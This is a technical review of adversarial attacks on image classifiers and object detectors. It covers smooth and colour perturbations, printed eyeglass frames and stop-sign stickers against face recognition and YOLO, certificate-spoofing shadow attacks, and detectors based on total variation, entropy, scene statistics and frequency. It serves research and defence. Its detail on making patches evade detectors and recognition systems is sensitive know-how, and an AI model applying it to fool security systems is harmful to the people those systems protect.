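The smooth version scored as less distorted for 93% of the photographs on a formula designed to predict how distorted an image looks to people. Zhang and colleagues could not see the smooth perturbation even after exaggerating local contrast, a technique they call adversarial magnification. For a few photographs, a perturbation that copies the smoothness of the image can vary in only limited ways. One of these, an image with flat stripes, received one of the attack's largest changes.

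The method of Zhang and colleagues makes detection harder for a defender who judges roughness by a single threshold, because it puts the rough parts of the perturbation where the photograph is already rough and extra neighbour differences are hardest to notice. Dabouei's SmoothFool, also from 2020, instead makes the perturbation smooth everywhere. Dabouei reported that extremely smooth perturbations exist for several widely used networks, and that smoothness helped perturbations made for one network work on others. Sharma and colleagues had not found that benefit between normally trained networks, so it may depend on how the attacker makes the pattern smooth.

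### Shifting the colours of whole regions

A colour attack that applies a fixed rule to every pixel changes identical colours identically, so its perturbation is constant wherever the photograph's colour is constant. Where neighbouring colours differ slightly, the effect depends on the rule. If an attacker passes every pixel value through the same curve $f$, a small difference $d$ between two neighbours becomes approximately $f'(x)\,d$, where $f'(x)$ is the slope of the curve at their value $x$. A uniform shift has a slope of 1, so it leaves the difference unchanged.

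A change of hue can be just as hard to detect from neighbour differences. Rotating the hue by a third of the colour circle turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. The image looks very different, but the three channels have just swapped places, so the sum of their total variations is the same.

Hosseini and Poovendran published an early attack of this kind in 2018. It tries random shifts of the whole image's hue and saturation until the model makes a mistake. Because nothing limits the shift, the results can include blue people and purple grass. ColorFool, a later attack, uses another network to find people, sky, vegetation and water, then restricts the colour changes in those regions. It shifts regions separately, which can add jumps in colour at their borders, but most of those borders should already be edges in the photograph.

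*Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) compared several colour attacks with an ordinary per-pixel attack on 1,000 photographs. One, ReColorAdv from *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, has to change similar colours in similar ways. Another, cAdv, removes the colour from a photograph and uses a network to recolour it so that it misleads the classifier. The paper's own attack, AdvCF, adjusts brightness curves for the red, green and blue channels, much as a photographer would in editing software.

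| Attack | Success against the network it was made for | Success against ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, budget 16/255 | 100% | 34.5% |
| cAdv | 93.0% | 31.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 90.0% | 36.8% |
| AdvCF | 88.7% | 35.8% |
| ColorFool | 60.2% | 41.6% |

Zhao and colleagues adjusted the strength of the attacks to make them perform similarly against networks they were not made for, so the last column mostly reflects that choice. The middle column is more informative. An attacker who could only alter colours by rule still misled the network about nine times in ten when using the network's internal calculations. ColorFool makes up to 500 random attempts without using those calculations, so its lower rate is weak evidence about colour changes in general.

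The curves in AdvCF do not guarantee that differences between neighbouring pixels stay small. Each curve in this comparison had 64 straight pieces, and one piece could be steep enough to multiply these differences by about 13, though only within a sixty-fourth of the brightness range. A gentle gradient in a sky could then become a visible band. Defenders might detect such extreme curves, but a mild curve, like those photographers routinely use, would leave very few traces.

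People notice colour attacks more easily than small pixel changes, and the attacks rely on looking like ordinary editing. Zhao and colleagues showed people pairs of attacked images beside the original and asked which of the two they would rather share on social media. Participants preferred cAdv to ColorFool 74% of the time and AdvCF to ColorFool 60% of the time. Because they were choosing between two attacked images, the results don't measure how often someone would accept one without suspicion.

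Zhao and colleagues also trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one on ordinary per-pixel attacks and the other on AdvCF. The network trained on per-pixel attacks classified 49.6% of images correctly under that type of attack, but only 16.5% under AdvCF. The one trained on AdvCF classified 54.0% correctly under AdvCF and 5.5% under the per-pixel attack. Training on faint, rough changes gave little protection against large, smooth ones, and vice versa.

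### Smooth changes and robustness certificates

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size can change the model's answer for a given image. One such defence, randomised smoothing, smooths the model's decisions rather than the image. The model classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and the most common answer is used. The larger the majority, the larger the perturbation the certificate covers.

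Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein showed in 2020 that an attacker can obtain such a certificate for a wrong answer. Their Shadow Attack searches for a large change that people will accept as natural, without requiring it to stay below the certified size. It penalises the change's total variation, its average colour shift in each channel, and differences between its channels. The last penalty favours changes that make an area lighter or darker without altering its hue, so the result can look like a soft shadow.

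The certificates for these attacked images were often about as large as those for ordinary photographs, and sometimes larger. This is consistent with the mathematics, because a certificate for an attacked image guarantees that small further changes will not alter the answer, but not that the answer was right. A large certificate is therefore not a sign that the input is trustworthy.

Experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest why smooth changes suit this purpose. Networks trained on noisy images, as randomised smoothing normally requires, became much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. When Yin and colleagues added random patterns containing only the lowest frequencies to CIFAR-10 images, a network trained with noise made more than twice as many errors as a normally trained one. Training that makes a model ignore fine noise can leave it more dependent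 on broad areas of light and dark, which the Shadow Attack changes.

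## Experiments with printed or displayed patterns and real cameras

An attacker who prints a pattern does not control the pixels that reach the model. The printer changes the colours, the camera blurs the pattern and adds noise, and software usually shrinks the photograph before the model receives it. Sharif and colleagues expected a smooth pattern to survive this process better than a rough one, and also to look less suspicious. Testing the first claim requires photographing the same attack with and without the smoothness penalty, while testing the second requires showing both versions to people.

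### The eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues tested their frames on three wearers, all authors of the paper, and two face-recognition networks. One network could recognise 10 people and the other 143, including the three wearers in both cases. Each wearer had two goals against each network: to be mistaken for anyone else (dodging) and to be mistaken for one randomly chosen person (impersonation). The program that designed the frames minimised

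$$\sum_{x \in X} L(x + r) + 0.15\,TV(r) + 0.25\,NPS(r),$$

where $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, $r$ is the pattern on the frames, and $L$ is low when the network gives the answer the attacker wants. The non-printability score, $NPS$, is low when every pixel is close to one of 30 colours that the printer can produce. At each step the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because real glasses move on the face.

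The researchers printed the frames on glossy paper, at about 22 cents a pair, and glued them to real glasses. They took 30 to 50 photographs per session in a room without exterior windows, while the wearer stayed at a fixed distance and kept a neutral expression. The last column of the table counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence passed a threshold like those that operators of such systems set.

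| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C (larger frames) | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C could not dodge the smaller network with the standard frames. The researchers suspected this was because he was the only one of them who wore glasses in that network's training photographs. Frames covering 10% of the image instead of about 6% worked, but were more conspicuous.

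The photographs in a session show the same person in the same room, so the impersonation results amount to six attempts, of which four mostly succeeded. No wearer tried on frames with an ordinary pattern, so some of the dodging may have come from covering part of the face. In a digital test on Face++, randomly coloured glasses were enough for dodging in several images. The impersonation results are still better evidence than the dodging results, because covering part of a face is much less likely to make a network identify the wearer as one particular other person.

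The experiment shows that a smooth printed pattern can work, but it doesn't show that smoothness helped, because Sharif and colleagues never printed frames designed without the TV term. Each design took hours to compute, so they could not explore many alternatives and chose a weight for the term that worked.

Sharif and colleagues measured how much printing distorts a pattern. When they let a digital attack alter the whole face, it changed each pixel by 1.7 on average, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times as much. This is a good reason to replace faint perturbations with strong ones on a small area, but it is weaker evidence for smoothness, because the average does not separate errors that smoothness reduces from errors that it doesn't. If the ink is too dark everywhere, a smooth pattern suffers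 as much as a rough one, and Sharif and colleagues corrected for such errors separately by measuring which colours the printer produced. Smoothness does help when the errors at each pixel are independent, because averaging over blocks of four by four pixels reduces these errors to about a quarter and preserves a smooth pattern, but erases a fine checkerboard.

### How distance and resizing erase detail

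Changes of scale provide a more direct argument for smoothness. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) point out that colours mix whenever a patch becomes smaller in the image, because the camera is further away or software shrinks the photograph. Each pixel then averages a larger area of the patch, which weakens fine patterns.

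The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that a camera has a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees and that the model receives an image 608 pixels wide. At 2 metres each pixel covers about 4 millimetres of a surface facing the camera, and at 9 metres it covers about 17. If a pixel covers a width $s$ of a pattern of stripes that repeats every $\lambda$, the average within the pixel keeps a fraction

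$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi s/\lambda)}{\pi s/\lambda}\right|$$

of the stripes' contrast.

| Stripes repeat every | Contrast left at 2 metres | Contrast left at 9 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 94% | 16% |
| 10 cm | nearly 100% | 95% |

A patch 40 centimetres wide spans about 105 pixels at 2 metres but only 23 at 9 metres. At 9 metres, each cycle of the finer stripes covers barely more than one pixel, so the little contrast that remains appears as a false, coarser pattern. An attack that depends on fine detail should therefore work at close range and fail further away. A higher-resolution camera should extend the attack's range only if the software keeps the extra pixels.

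The benefit of a TV penalty should also depend on the rest of the attack. Many attackers optimise a patch over random changes of size, angle and brightness, which is called expectation over transformation. If those changes include shrinking the patch, the benefit of fine detail is lost, so the optimisation already tends to favour coarse patterns without a penalty on roughness. TV should help most when the attacker has not simulated the distances from which the camera will see the patch.

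### Attacks with and without total variation

The claim that penalising total variation (TV) extends an attack's range goes back to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), which adapted an earlier attack to make the YOLO v2 detector overlook stop signs. The earlier attack penalised the norm of the perturbation, a measure of its overall size. In initial experiments this gave very pixelated patterns, which worked less well as the camera moved away. Replacing the norm with TV gave smoother patterns and a longer effective range.

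They did not report how much longer the range became. They also compared TV with the earlier attack's norm penalty, rather than with no penalty. That norm ignores which pixels are neighbours, so it did not encourage smoothness.

All their main experiments used TV. They filmed each sign starting 30 feet (about 9 metres) away until it left the camera's view, and counted the frames in which the detector missed it.

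| Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | 85.6% of 236 frames | 72.5% of 215 frames |
| Two rectangular stickers | 85.0% of 247 frames | 63.5% of 230 frames |

On the same outdoor videos, a different detector, Faster R-CNN, missed the poster sign in 40.2% of frames and the sticker sign in 18.9%. Even with smooth patterns, the attack failed in poor light, from far away or at sharp angles, where the camera recorded little more than the sign's shape, general colour and lettering. Eykholt and colleagues suggested that an attack for such conditions would have to change those large features, for example with attachments that alter the sign's outline.

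Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed patches on a phone held near the mouth to stop a commercial face-recognition camera from identifying an authorised user. They tested patches made with and without total variation (TV). The attack succeeded in 56% of trials with TV and 48% without. On Face++ and another recognition model, the attacked face was also less similar to the original with TV than without. These results slightly favour TV, although they argued that a screen removes the need for it.

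The difference on the real camera is too small to settle the question. Five volunteers each used five patches of each type, with five trials per patch, so the two rates correspond to 70 and 60 successes out of 125. Even if the trials were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Repeated trials of the same patch on the same person are not independent, so the evidence is even weaker.

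Both versions also made a larger patch and shrank it by taking the median of each block of pixels, because the attack was designed against recognition models that take images of only 112 by 112 pixels. A single extreme pixel hardly affects a median, so the attack could gain little from isolated specks even without TV. A screen avoids printing errors but not camera errors, which were the ones that Sharif and colleagues had cited.

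The largest measured benefit comes from a test in a simulator. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage for a whole car in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*. They tested it at simulated distances of 5 to 40 metres in four types of light, and counted an attack as successful when a detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50%.

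| Detectors | With TV | Without TV |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to design the camouflage | 76.8% | 63.7% |
| Convolutional networks | 82.1% | 67.9% |
| Transformers | 80.0% | 66.5% |

The large benefit fits the estimate above, since at 40 metres the car's fine texture is far too small to appear in the image. It fits less well with the idea that simulating distance makes TV unnecessary, because the training images covered the same distances. Liu and colleagues also suggest that fine noise can improve the attack's score on the current training view without helping on others, so suppressing it favours patterns that work from many views. If so, TV can help a physical attack for reasons that have little to do with how faithfully a camera records the pattern.

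They also tested the camouflage physically, on a 1:18 scale model of a car covered in printed film. It succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the group of detectors. They photographed only the complete version, so they showed the benefit of TV only in the simulator.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) found a much smaller effect. They photographed real scenes from many angles and built three-dimensional reconstructions in which they could place a patch on an object and view it from any position. They tried TV weights of 0, 0.5, 2.5 and 5 in an attack meant to make a classifier give one particular wrong answer. Higher weights tended to raise the success rate a little near the best viewing distance, and the patch kept slightly more of its success as the camera moved away. The patch worked over about the same range of distances and angles at every weight.

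Simulating changes of viewpoint mattered far more. Without any random transformations during design, the patches almost never worked from new positions. Random changes in perspective, rotation, position and scale accounted for most of the improvement. Patches designed with only blur, noise and file compression, or with only reduced resolution, had success rates close to zero from most positions. The result for reduced resolution is surprising if loss of detail is the main obstacle. It suggests that a patch has to work at different angles and positions before preserving its details helps.

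All the patches in the TV comparison used these random transformations, including changes of scale, which may explain why TV added so little. The comparison is also least reliable beyond 3 metres, where TV should matter most, because the reconstructions considerably overestimated the success of real printed patches at those distances. Yuan and Zhang therefore based their main conclusions on shorter distances.

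The four studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. None of them found a clear benefit in a test that used a printed pattern and a real camera, changed only the TV term, and reported the success rates. The best-supported conclusion is that a TV penalty rarely harms a physical attack and sometimes helps it considerably, depending on the range of distances and how the attacker simulates them.

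### Flat regions instead of a penalty

Total variation (TV) does not set a minimum size for the features of a patch. Bagley and colleagues imposed a coarse structure directly by dividing the patch into areas of uniform colour called superpixels. An algorithm groups pixels that are similar in position and colour, using two numbers for position and three for colour, then gives each pixel the average colour of its group.

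Earlier attacks had fixed the groups before optimising the colours. Bagley and colleagues regrouped the pixels during the optimisation, so the borders could move as the patch changed. If $S$ is one group and $\hat{c}_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$ after averaging, a change to the original colour $c_k$ of any pixel in the group affects the attack's loss $L$ by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{c}_i},$$

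where $|S|$ is the number of pixels in the group. Each pixel thus moves in the direction that is best on average for its whole group. If half the pixels would benefit from becoming brighter and the other half equally from becoming darker, the group does not change at all. The method rules out fine noise but allows sharp borders, so the result resembles the piecewise constant images that Mahendran and Vedaldi described in 2015 more than the gradual changes in the 2016 statement.

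The table gives digital results for patches placed on photographs of people. The score is YOLO v2's average precision, where 100 means it detects people as well as it did without a patch. A lower score means a stronger attack.

| Patch | Score |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 92.2 |
| Older patch with TV and a printability term | 25.0 |
| The same method without the printability term | 44.6 |
| Patch divided into regions only after training | 30.6 |
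| Superpixel patch, 4,000 regions | 22.2 |
| Superpixel patch, 3,600 regions | 16.3 |

Uniform regions evidently do not have to weaken an attack if there are enough of them, but with fewer than about 1,000 the attack was ineffective. Adding TV to the superpixel patches made almost no difference in the digital tests, presumably because the regions had already removed most of the roughness. The older patch also used TV, so the comparison is between TV alone and TV with superpixels.

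The advantage of the superpixel patches is less certain than it appears from the scores. The printability term restricts colours, which should not help in a purely digital test, yet removing it made the older method much worse. This is probably because results vary a lot between training runs, in which case a lead of 3 or 9 points could be partly luck. Another reason for doubt is that Bagley and colleagues tried dozens of settings for their own method.

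One physical test of superpixel patches was unusually well controlled. The researchers placed a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, in a laboratory with fixed lighting, and changed the patch on the screen without moving anything else. They filmed from distances of 2 to 9 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. The superpixel patches lowered the detector's confidence more than an older patch did at most distances and angles.

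All the trained patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away, as expected, because distance averages out detail, but their performance changed sharply between some neighbouring distances. With real people instead of cut-outs, both the older patch and a superpixel patch failed in most of the positions and rotations tested. Bagley and colleagues did not report the results of physical tests against other detectors because the patches worked too poorly. Coarse regions may help a patch work at different scales, but they don't make it reliable.

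### How far the results carry over to other settings

A result from a physical experiment applies to a particular object, model, distance and angle. To measure how much these factors matter, Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including three traffic signs, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 305 photographs of each object. They compared the results with two simulations, one using their three-dimensional reconstruction and the other using the common shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into an image.

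| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Reconstruction | Pasted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |

At close range and a steep angle, the pasted picture seemed to work 60% of the time, but the printed patch almost never did. An attack paper that relies on pasted pictures could therefore report a high success rate for views in which the real object rarely works.

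The reconstruction came much closer to the printed patches, with an overall success rate of 46.0% against their 45.3%. This is partly because its errors cancelled out, since its rate was too low for close frontal views and too high beyond 3 metres. The high success at steep angles from 1 to 3 metres is odd, given the failure at similar angles closer up. With only seven objects, the rows may contain different mixtures of objects, so the table is not a sound basis for a general rule about distance and angle.

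Yuan and Zhang used reconstructions of 59 scenes centred on one object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. A patch designed from one view usually worked best near that view and lost much of its effect elsewhere, especially when it had to produce one particular wrong answer. In the driving scenes, the loss depended on which way the camera moved, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. Moving one way could turn the sign edge-on, and moving the other way could make the patch easier to see. Two detectors also had different weak points on the same views. The tests with three wearers in one room and with stop signs filmed from 9 metres therefore show what can happen, but their success rates do not transfer to other places or models.

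Many physical tests use short distances, where cameras capture fine detail best. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested printed patches 24 centimetres wide at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. They describe 1.5 metres as far range, but a surveillance camera may be many times further from the people it films.

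*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested altered traffic signs, printed on A4 paper, at the same three distances. Across all distances and angles, 78.3% of the printed signs fooled the network they were designed for, and 43% to 52% fooled three other networks. The success rate fell with distance. The paper signs were at most 21 centimetres wide, so the longest distance is equivalent to at least 4 metres for a real sign 60 centimetres wide, which is still very close for a car. Both attacks include a smoothness term, but neither study tested the printed patterns without it.

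### Whether people find smooth patterns less suspicious

Attack papers claim that smoothness makes a pattern less conspicuous more often than they test it. Sharif and colleagues wrote in 2016 that inconspicuousness is subjective and that only studies with human subjects can measure it adequately, but they left such studies for later work. Their eyeglass frames also had an advantage unrelated to smoothness, because wearing glasses is ordinary.

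Yan and colleagues say that their smoothness term, the squared penalty, makes the patch less conspicuous. They paired it with a term that requires a minimum amount of contrast, so that the patch does not become plain. They removed the three terms aimed at the detector one at a time to measure each one's contribution, but they did not test the smoothness term this way, and no observers judged the patches. They acknowledge that the patches could look more natural.

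Ji and colleagues used formulas instead of human observers to compare altered images with the originals. Their attack changes only a narrow band around the edge of a traffic sign and tries to match the sign's colours and texture, with TV as one term among many. It scored 0.929 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. A conventional adversarial patch, a visible square pasted onto the sign, scored higher, at 0.959, because it covered only about 3.5% of the image and left the rest unchanged. A person would probably notice the square at once, so a high similarity score is poor evidence that nobody would become suspicious.

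Smoothness can make a pattern easier to see, as Sharma and colleagues found with digital perturbations. On a physical object, the effect should depend on the observer's distance. Someone with normal eyesight can distinguish details of about one sixtieth of a degree, which is about 0.9 millimetres at 3 metres. If the 224-pixel face image covers about 20 centimetres, each pixel on the eyeglass frames is also about 0.9 millimetres wide. Beyond roughly 3 metres, pixel-sized noise on the frames would therefore blend into an even colour, while a smooth pattern with large coloured blotches would remain visible. Smoothness could therefore make the frames more noticeable from across a room, even though it may make them look more like a deliberate design up close.

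TV also limits only how quickly colours change, not which colours appear or where. A smooth pattern of pink and green on a traffic sign still looks strange, and a phone held in front of the mouth attracts attention whatever it displays. To isolate the effect of smoothness, researchers would have to show people the same object with rough and smooth patterns of similar colours and contrast, at several distances, alongside ordinary versions of the object. They would also need to ask whether anything looks wrong before mentioning an attack, because people told to expect one will inspect patterns they would otherwise ignore.

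## Experiments in detecting images with unnatural statistics

A program can check the statistics of every image before the model receives it, whether or not a person would notice anything odd. The simplest check measures roughness over the whole image and rejects any image above a fixed limit. It works poorly because roughness varies much more between photographs than an attack changes it in any one of them.

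Raising the value of a mid-grey pixel by 8 steps out of 255 increases its light by about 14%, which is half the standard deviation that Huang and Mumford found for the difference between neighbouring pixels. The same 8 steps add about 49% to the light of a dark pixel with a value of 40, and 7% to that of a bright pixel with a value of 240.

The surroundings matter even more. Suppose the difference between neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of 1 step in a clear sky and 30 steps in foliage, and an attacker moves every pixel up or down by 8 steps at random. The standard deviation rises to about 11 steps in the sky, but only to about 32 in the foliage. The attacked sky is still much smoother than untouched foliage, so no single limit can flag the sky without also flagging the foliage. Detectors therefore have to compare similar content, and the main designs differ in what they compare.

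### Blocks compared with the rest of the image

The defence in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*, which looks for blocks with an unusually high TV, takes its limit from the image under test. In a 224-by-224 image, it uses 64 blocks of 28 by 28 pixels per colour channel. A quarter of the blocks have a TV below $Q_1$, and three quarters have one below $Q_3$. The program flags a block as part of a possible patch if its TV is higher than

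$$Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1).$$

It then blanks the flagged blocks and fills them in.

This standard rule for finding outliers also finds some in clean data. If the blocks' scores followed a Gaussian distribution, about 0.35% would exceed the limit, so about one clean image in five would have at least one flagged block in any given channel. If they followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, one block in 32 would exceed it, an average of two per channel in each image. In a photograph of a bird against a clear sky, the sky may fill more than three quarters of the blocks. Both quartiles are then very low, so the blocks containing the bird exceed the limit.

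The researchers tested ten patches, each covering 5% to 6% of an ImageNet photograph. They measured how often networks classified the images correctly, but did not report a detection rate or a false-positive rate. The nearest substitute for a false-positive rate is the loss of accuracy on clean photographs. The defence lowered the average accuracy of six networks on these from 69.9% to 66.7%. Using blocks of 7 by 7 pixels lowered accuracy considerably more, because the defence flagged more clean areas. Blocks of 112 by 112 made patches harder to detect. The defender therefore has to guess the patch size in advance.

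Several patches at once can also raise the threshold. The defended networks classified between 49 and 72 of 100 test images correctly with one patch, but only 12 to 33 with four. The researchers attribute the drop to how much of the scene four patches hide, but the threshold may also contribute. Each patch is about 50 pixels wide and touches four to nine blocks, so four patches can easily touch more than a quarter of the 64 blocks, in which case $Q_3$ is itself the score of a patched block.

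### Entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, looked for patches by their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values in an area are. If a fraction $p_v$ of the pixels in a window have the value $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

It is zero for a uniform area and at most 8 bits when there are 256 possible values.

In 50-by-50-pixel samples, the mean entropy of patches was at least about 30% higher than that of photographs, although the two distributions overlapped slightly. The investigators also tracked one patch during its design, starting from a uniform area. Its entropy quickly passed the average for photographs and approached that of random noise.

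Their detector works in four steps:

1. Slide a window over the image and record the entropy at each position.
2. Keep only the positions above a threshold, which equals the mean entropy of clean images plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The multiple depends partly on the image under test, because a fixed threshold did not suit varied outdoor scenes.
3. Discard small scattered areas, which usually come from natural edges.
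4. Use a small neural network, trained on likely patch positions and shapes, to complete the outline of what remains.

The table shows the share of patches that the program located. A patch counts as located if the overlap between the marked area and the true patch is more than half of their combined area. The last column is for an older method that detects steep changes between pixels.

| Photographs | Entropy | Steep changes |
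|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 87.2% | 44.5% |
| Pascal VOC (varied scenes) | 90.7% | 34.3% |
| CASIA (people indoors) | 93.5% | 57.3% |
| INRIA (people outdoors) | 38.8% | 73.1% |

The last row is the important exception. The paper's results label the patch in this row "naturalistic", meaning that an image generator made it to resemble a real object, but the description of the experiments pairs these photographs with an ordinary patch. The failure could therefore come from the look of the patch or from the busy outdoor background. In other tests, the defence restored up to 76% of the detections that naturalistic patches had suppressed. Tarchoun and colleagues concluded that even natural-looking patches have high entropy.

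The paper gives no false-positive rate for clean images. On ImageNet photographs with a patch that had failed to mislead the network, the repair made 2.8% of the correct answers wrong. *SpaNN* (2025) describes how the method could be used to detect attacked images by checking whether the network's answer changes after the repair. Wrongly marking a hedge would then cause no false alarm if the answer stayed the same.

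### Text, fabric, foliage and smooth patches

Entropy depends on how many pixels have each value, not on where they are. A ramp of 50 columns, each one step brighter than the last, has an entropy of 5.6 bits and almost no roughness, while a black-and-white checkerboard has an entropy of 1 bit and is as rough as an image can be. Detectors based on TV and on entropy should therefore make different mistakes. The table shows how the two formulas should behave in ideal cases.

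| Area | Total variation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | Low | Low |
| Black print covering a tenth of a white page | High | About 0.5 bits |
| Finely checked shirt in two colours | High | About 1 bit |
| Large flat logo | High only at its outlines | Low |
| Foliage | High | High |
| Smooth pattern with many colours | Low | High |
| Noisy adversarial patch | High | High |

Print and checked fabric should cause false alarms mainly in a total-variation (TV) detector, while a smooth patch with many colours should evade it. A patch with only a few colours is more likely to evade an entropy detector, though Tarchoun and colleagues found that such a restriction weakened the attack. These differences are less clear in real photographs, because sensor noise with a standard deviation of 2 steps gives even a blank wall an entropy of about 3 bits, and uneven lighting adds more.

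Foliage is a problem for both types. Tarchoun and colleagues list forests and urban scenes among the backgrounds with very high entropy. Their third step removes scattered areas, but a hedge is one compact area, like a patch. Neither they nor the researchers who used block-wise TV measured false alarms separately for text, logos or fabric, so the table's entries for those are untested.

Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) used a related clue, the large number of edges inside a patch. They tested it on parts of COCO and of APRICOT, a collection of photographs that show printed patches in real places. On images with a patch, the overlap between the marked area and the true one was over 88% of their combined area. This measures how precisely the method outlines a patch, but not how often it would mistake an ordinary object with many edges, such as a bookshelf, for one.

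### Pixels compared with their surroundings

A faint perturbation spread over the whole image leaves no outlying block to find. Kherchouche and colleagues instead measured each pixel against the contrast of its immediate surroundings. They introduced the method in a 2020 paper, *Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Natural Scene Statistics*, and extended it the next year in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche, 2021). For a pixel with value $I$, the normalised value is

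$$\hat{I} = \frac{I - \mu}{\sigma + c},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation in a 7-by-7-pixel area around it, with more weight near the centre, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In photographs, these values are roughly Gaussian, as Pitkow also noted.

The program describes each image with 18 numbers. Two give the width and shape of the distribution of normalised values. For the other 16, it multiplies each normalised value by its neighbour's in each of four directions, and records four numbers about each of the resulting distributions. The products are mostly positive where neighbours resemble each other, and average about zero in pure noise. A standard classifier then learns to separate clean from attacked images, using 1,000 of each.

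In the published results on CIFAR-10, with a per-pixel budget of about 8/255, the detector caught all successful attacks of three common types and wrongly flagged 2.0% of clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, it caught 98% to 100% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of clean images. On MNIST, it caught all of them, with 1.9% false positives. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, so the detector's success there can't depend on the statistics of natural scenes. The detector probably learned whatever separated clean from attacked images in each dataset.

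A wider test gave much worse results. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues retrained the detector, which three of the four researchers had helped to invent, and tested it on 18 white-box attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the results for a network that classified 89.1% of clean images correctly.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack | Attacks detected |
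|---|---|---|
| One step, budget 8/255 | 14.5% | 87.6% |
| Repeated steps, budget 16/255 | 0.3% | 93.2% |
| Repeated steps, budget 8/255 | 0.8% | 57.1% |
| Repeated steps, typical change about 2.3/255 | 5.5% | 13.7% |
| Repeated steps, typical change about 1.2/255 | 14.0% | 7.4% |

The detector also flagged 6.6% of clean images, so it did barely better than chance against the faintest attack in the table, which still ruined the network's accuracy. The detection rate averaged 47.9% over all 18 attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet it averaged 44.8%, and the detector flagged about 22% of clean images.

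The two studies disagree even about attacks that take repeated steps with a budget of 8/255, where detection fell from 100% to 57.1%. The studies used different networks. Aldahdooh and colleagues also trained the detector on six strengths of attack, most of them much stronger than this one, which may have made the detector less sensitive to faint changes. They attribute the false positives on Tiny-ImageNet to noisy photographs in the training data. This is plausible because dividing by a very small $\sigma$ amplifies sensor noise in a clear sky as much as an attack.

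### Magnifying an image for a human observer

Zhang and colleagues, who designed the perturbations that follow the smoothness of the photograph, used a similar formula to make attacks visible to people. Their adversarial magnification of an image $x$ is

$$\text{mag}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\beta\,\sigma + (1-\beta)\,\sigma_{\text{all}}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ is the standard deviation of the whole image and $\beta$ is 0.8. To find $\mu$ and $\sigma$, they gave more weight to nearby pixels of similar colour, so that an object's outline does not distort the values beside it.

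Including $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ keeps an unattacked sky looking smooth after magnification. If the standard deviation is 50 steps over the whole image but only 1 step locally in the sky, the sky's fine variation has a strength of $1/(0.8 + 10)$, or about 0.09, after magnification. If an attacker moves each pixel up or down by 8 steps at random, the strength rises to about 0.49, more than five times as much. In foliage with a local standard deviation of 40 steps, the strength is about 0.95 with or without the attack.

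Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the method with one photograph and six attacks. Noisy patterns became obvious in the magnified versions, and one was recognisable as a known perturbation designed to work on any image. The smooth attack stayed invisible. They didn't test the method with observers, so they had no detection rate or false-positive rate. They noted that a program might still find statistical traces that a person can't see.

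### Frequencies

In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) trained a simple classifier to recognise which spatial frequencies reveal an attack. They calculated the strength of every wave in each colour channel of a 32-by-32-pixel image, which gives about 3,000 numbers. Logistic regression then scores the image using a weighted sum of these numbers. They trained a separate detector for each type of attack on the VGG-16 network, using only images that fooled the network and their clean originals.

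The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The paper reports precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. The false-positive rates below are calculated from precision, using the fact that about half of the test images were attacked.

| Attack | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| One step, budget about 8/255 | 98.5% | 2.3% |
| Repeated steps, same budget | 93.5% | 6.5% |
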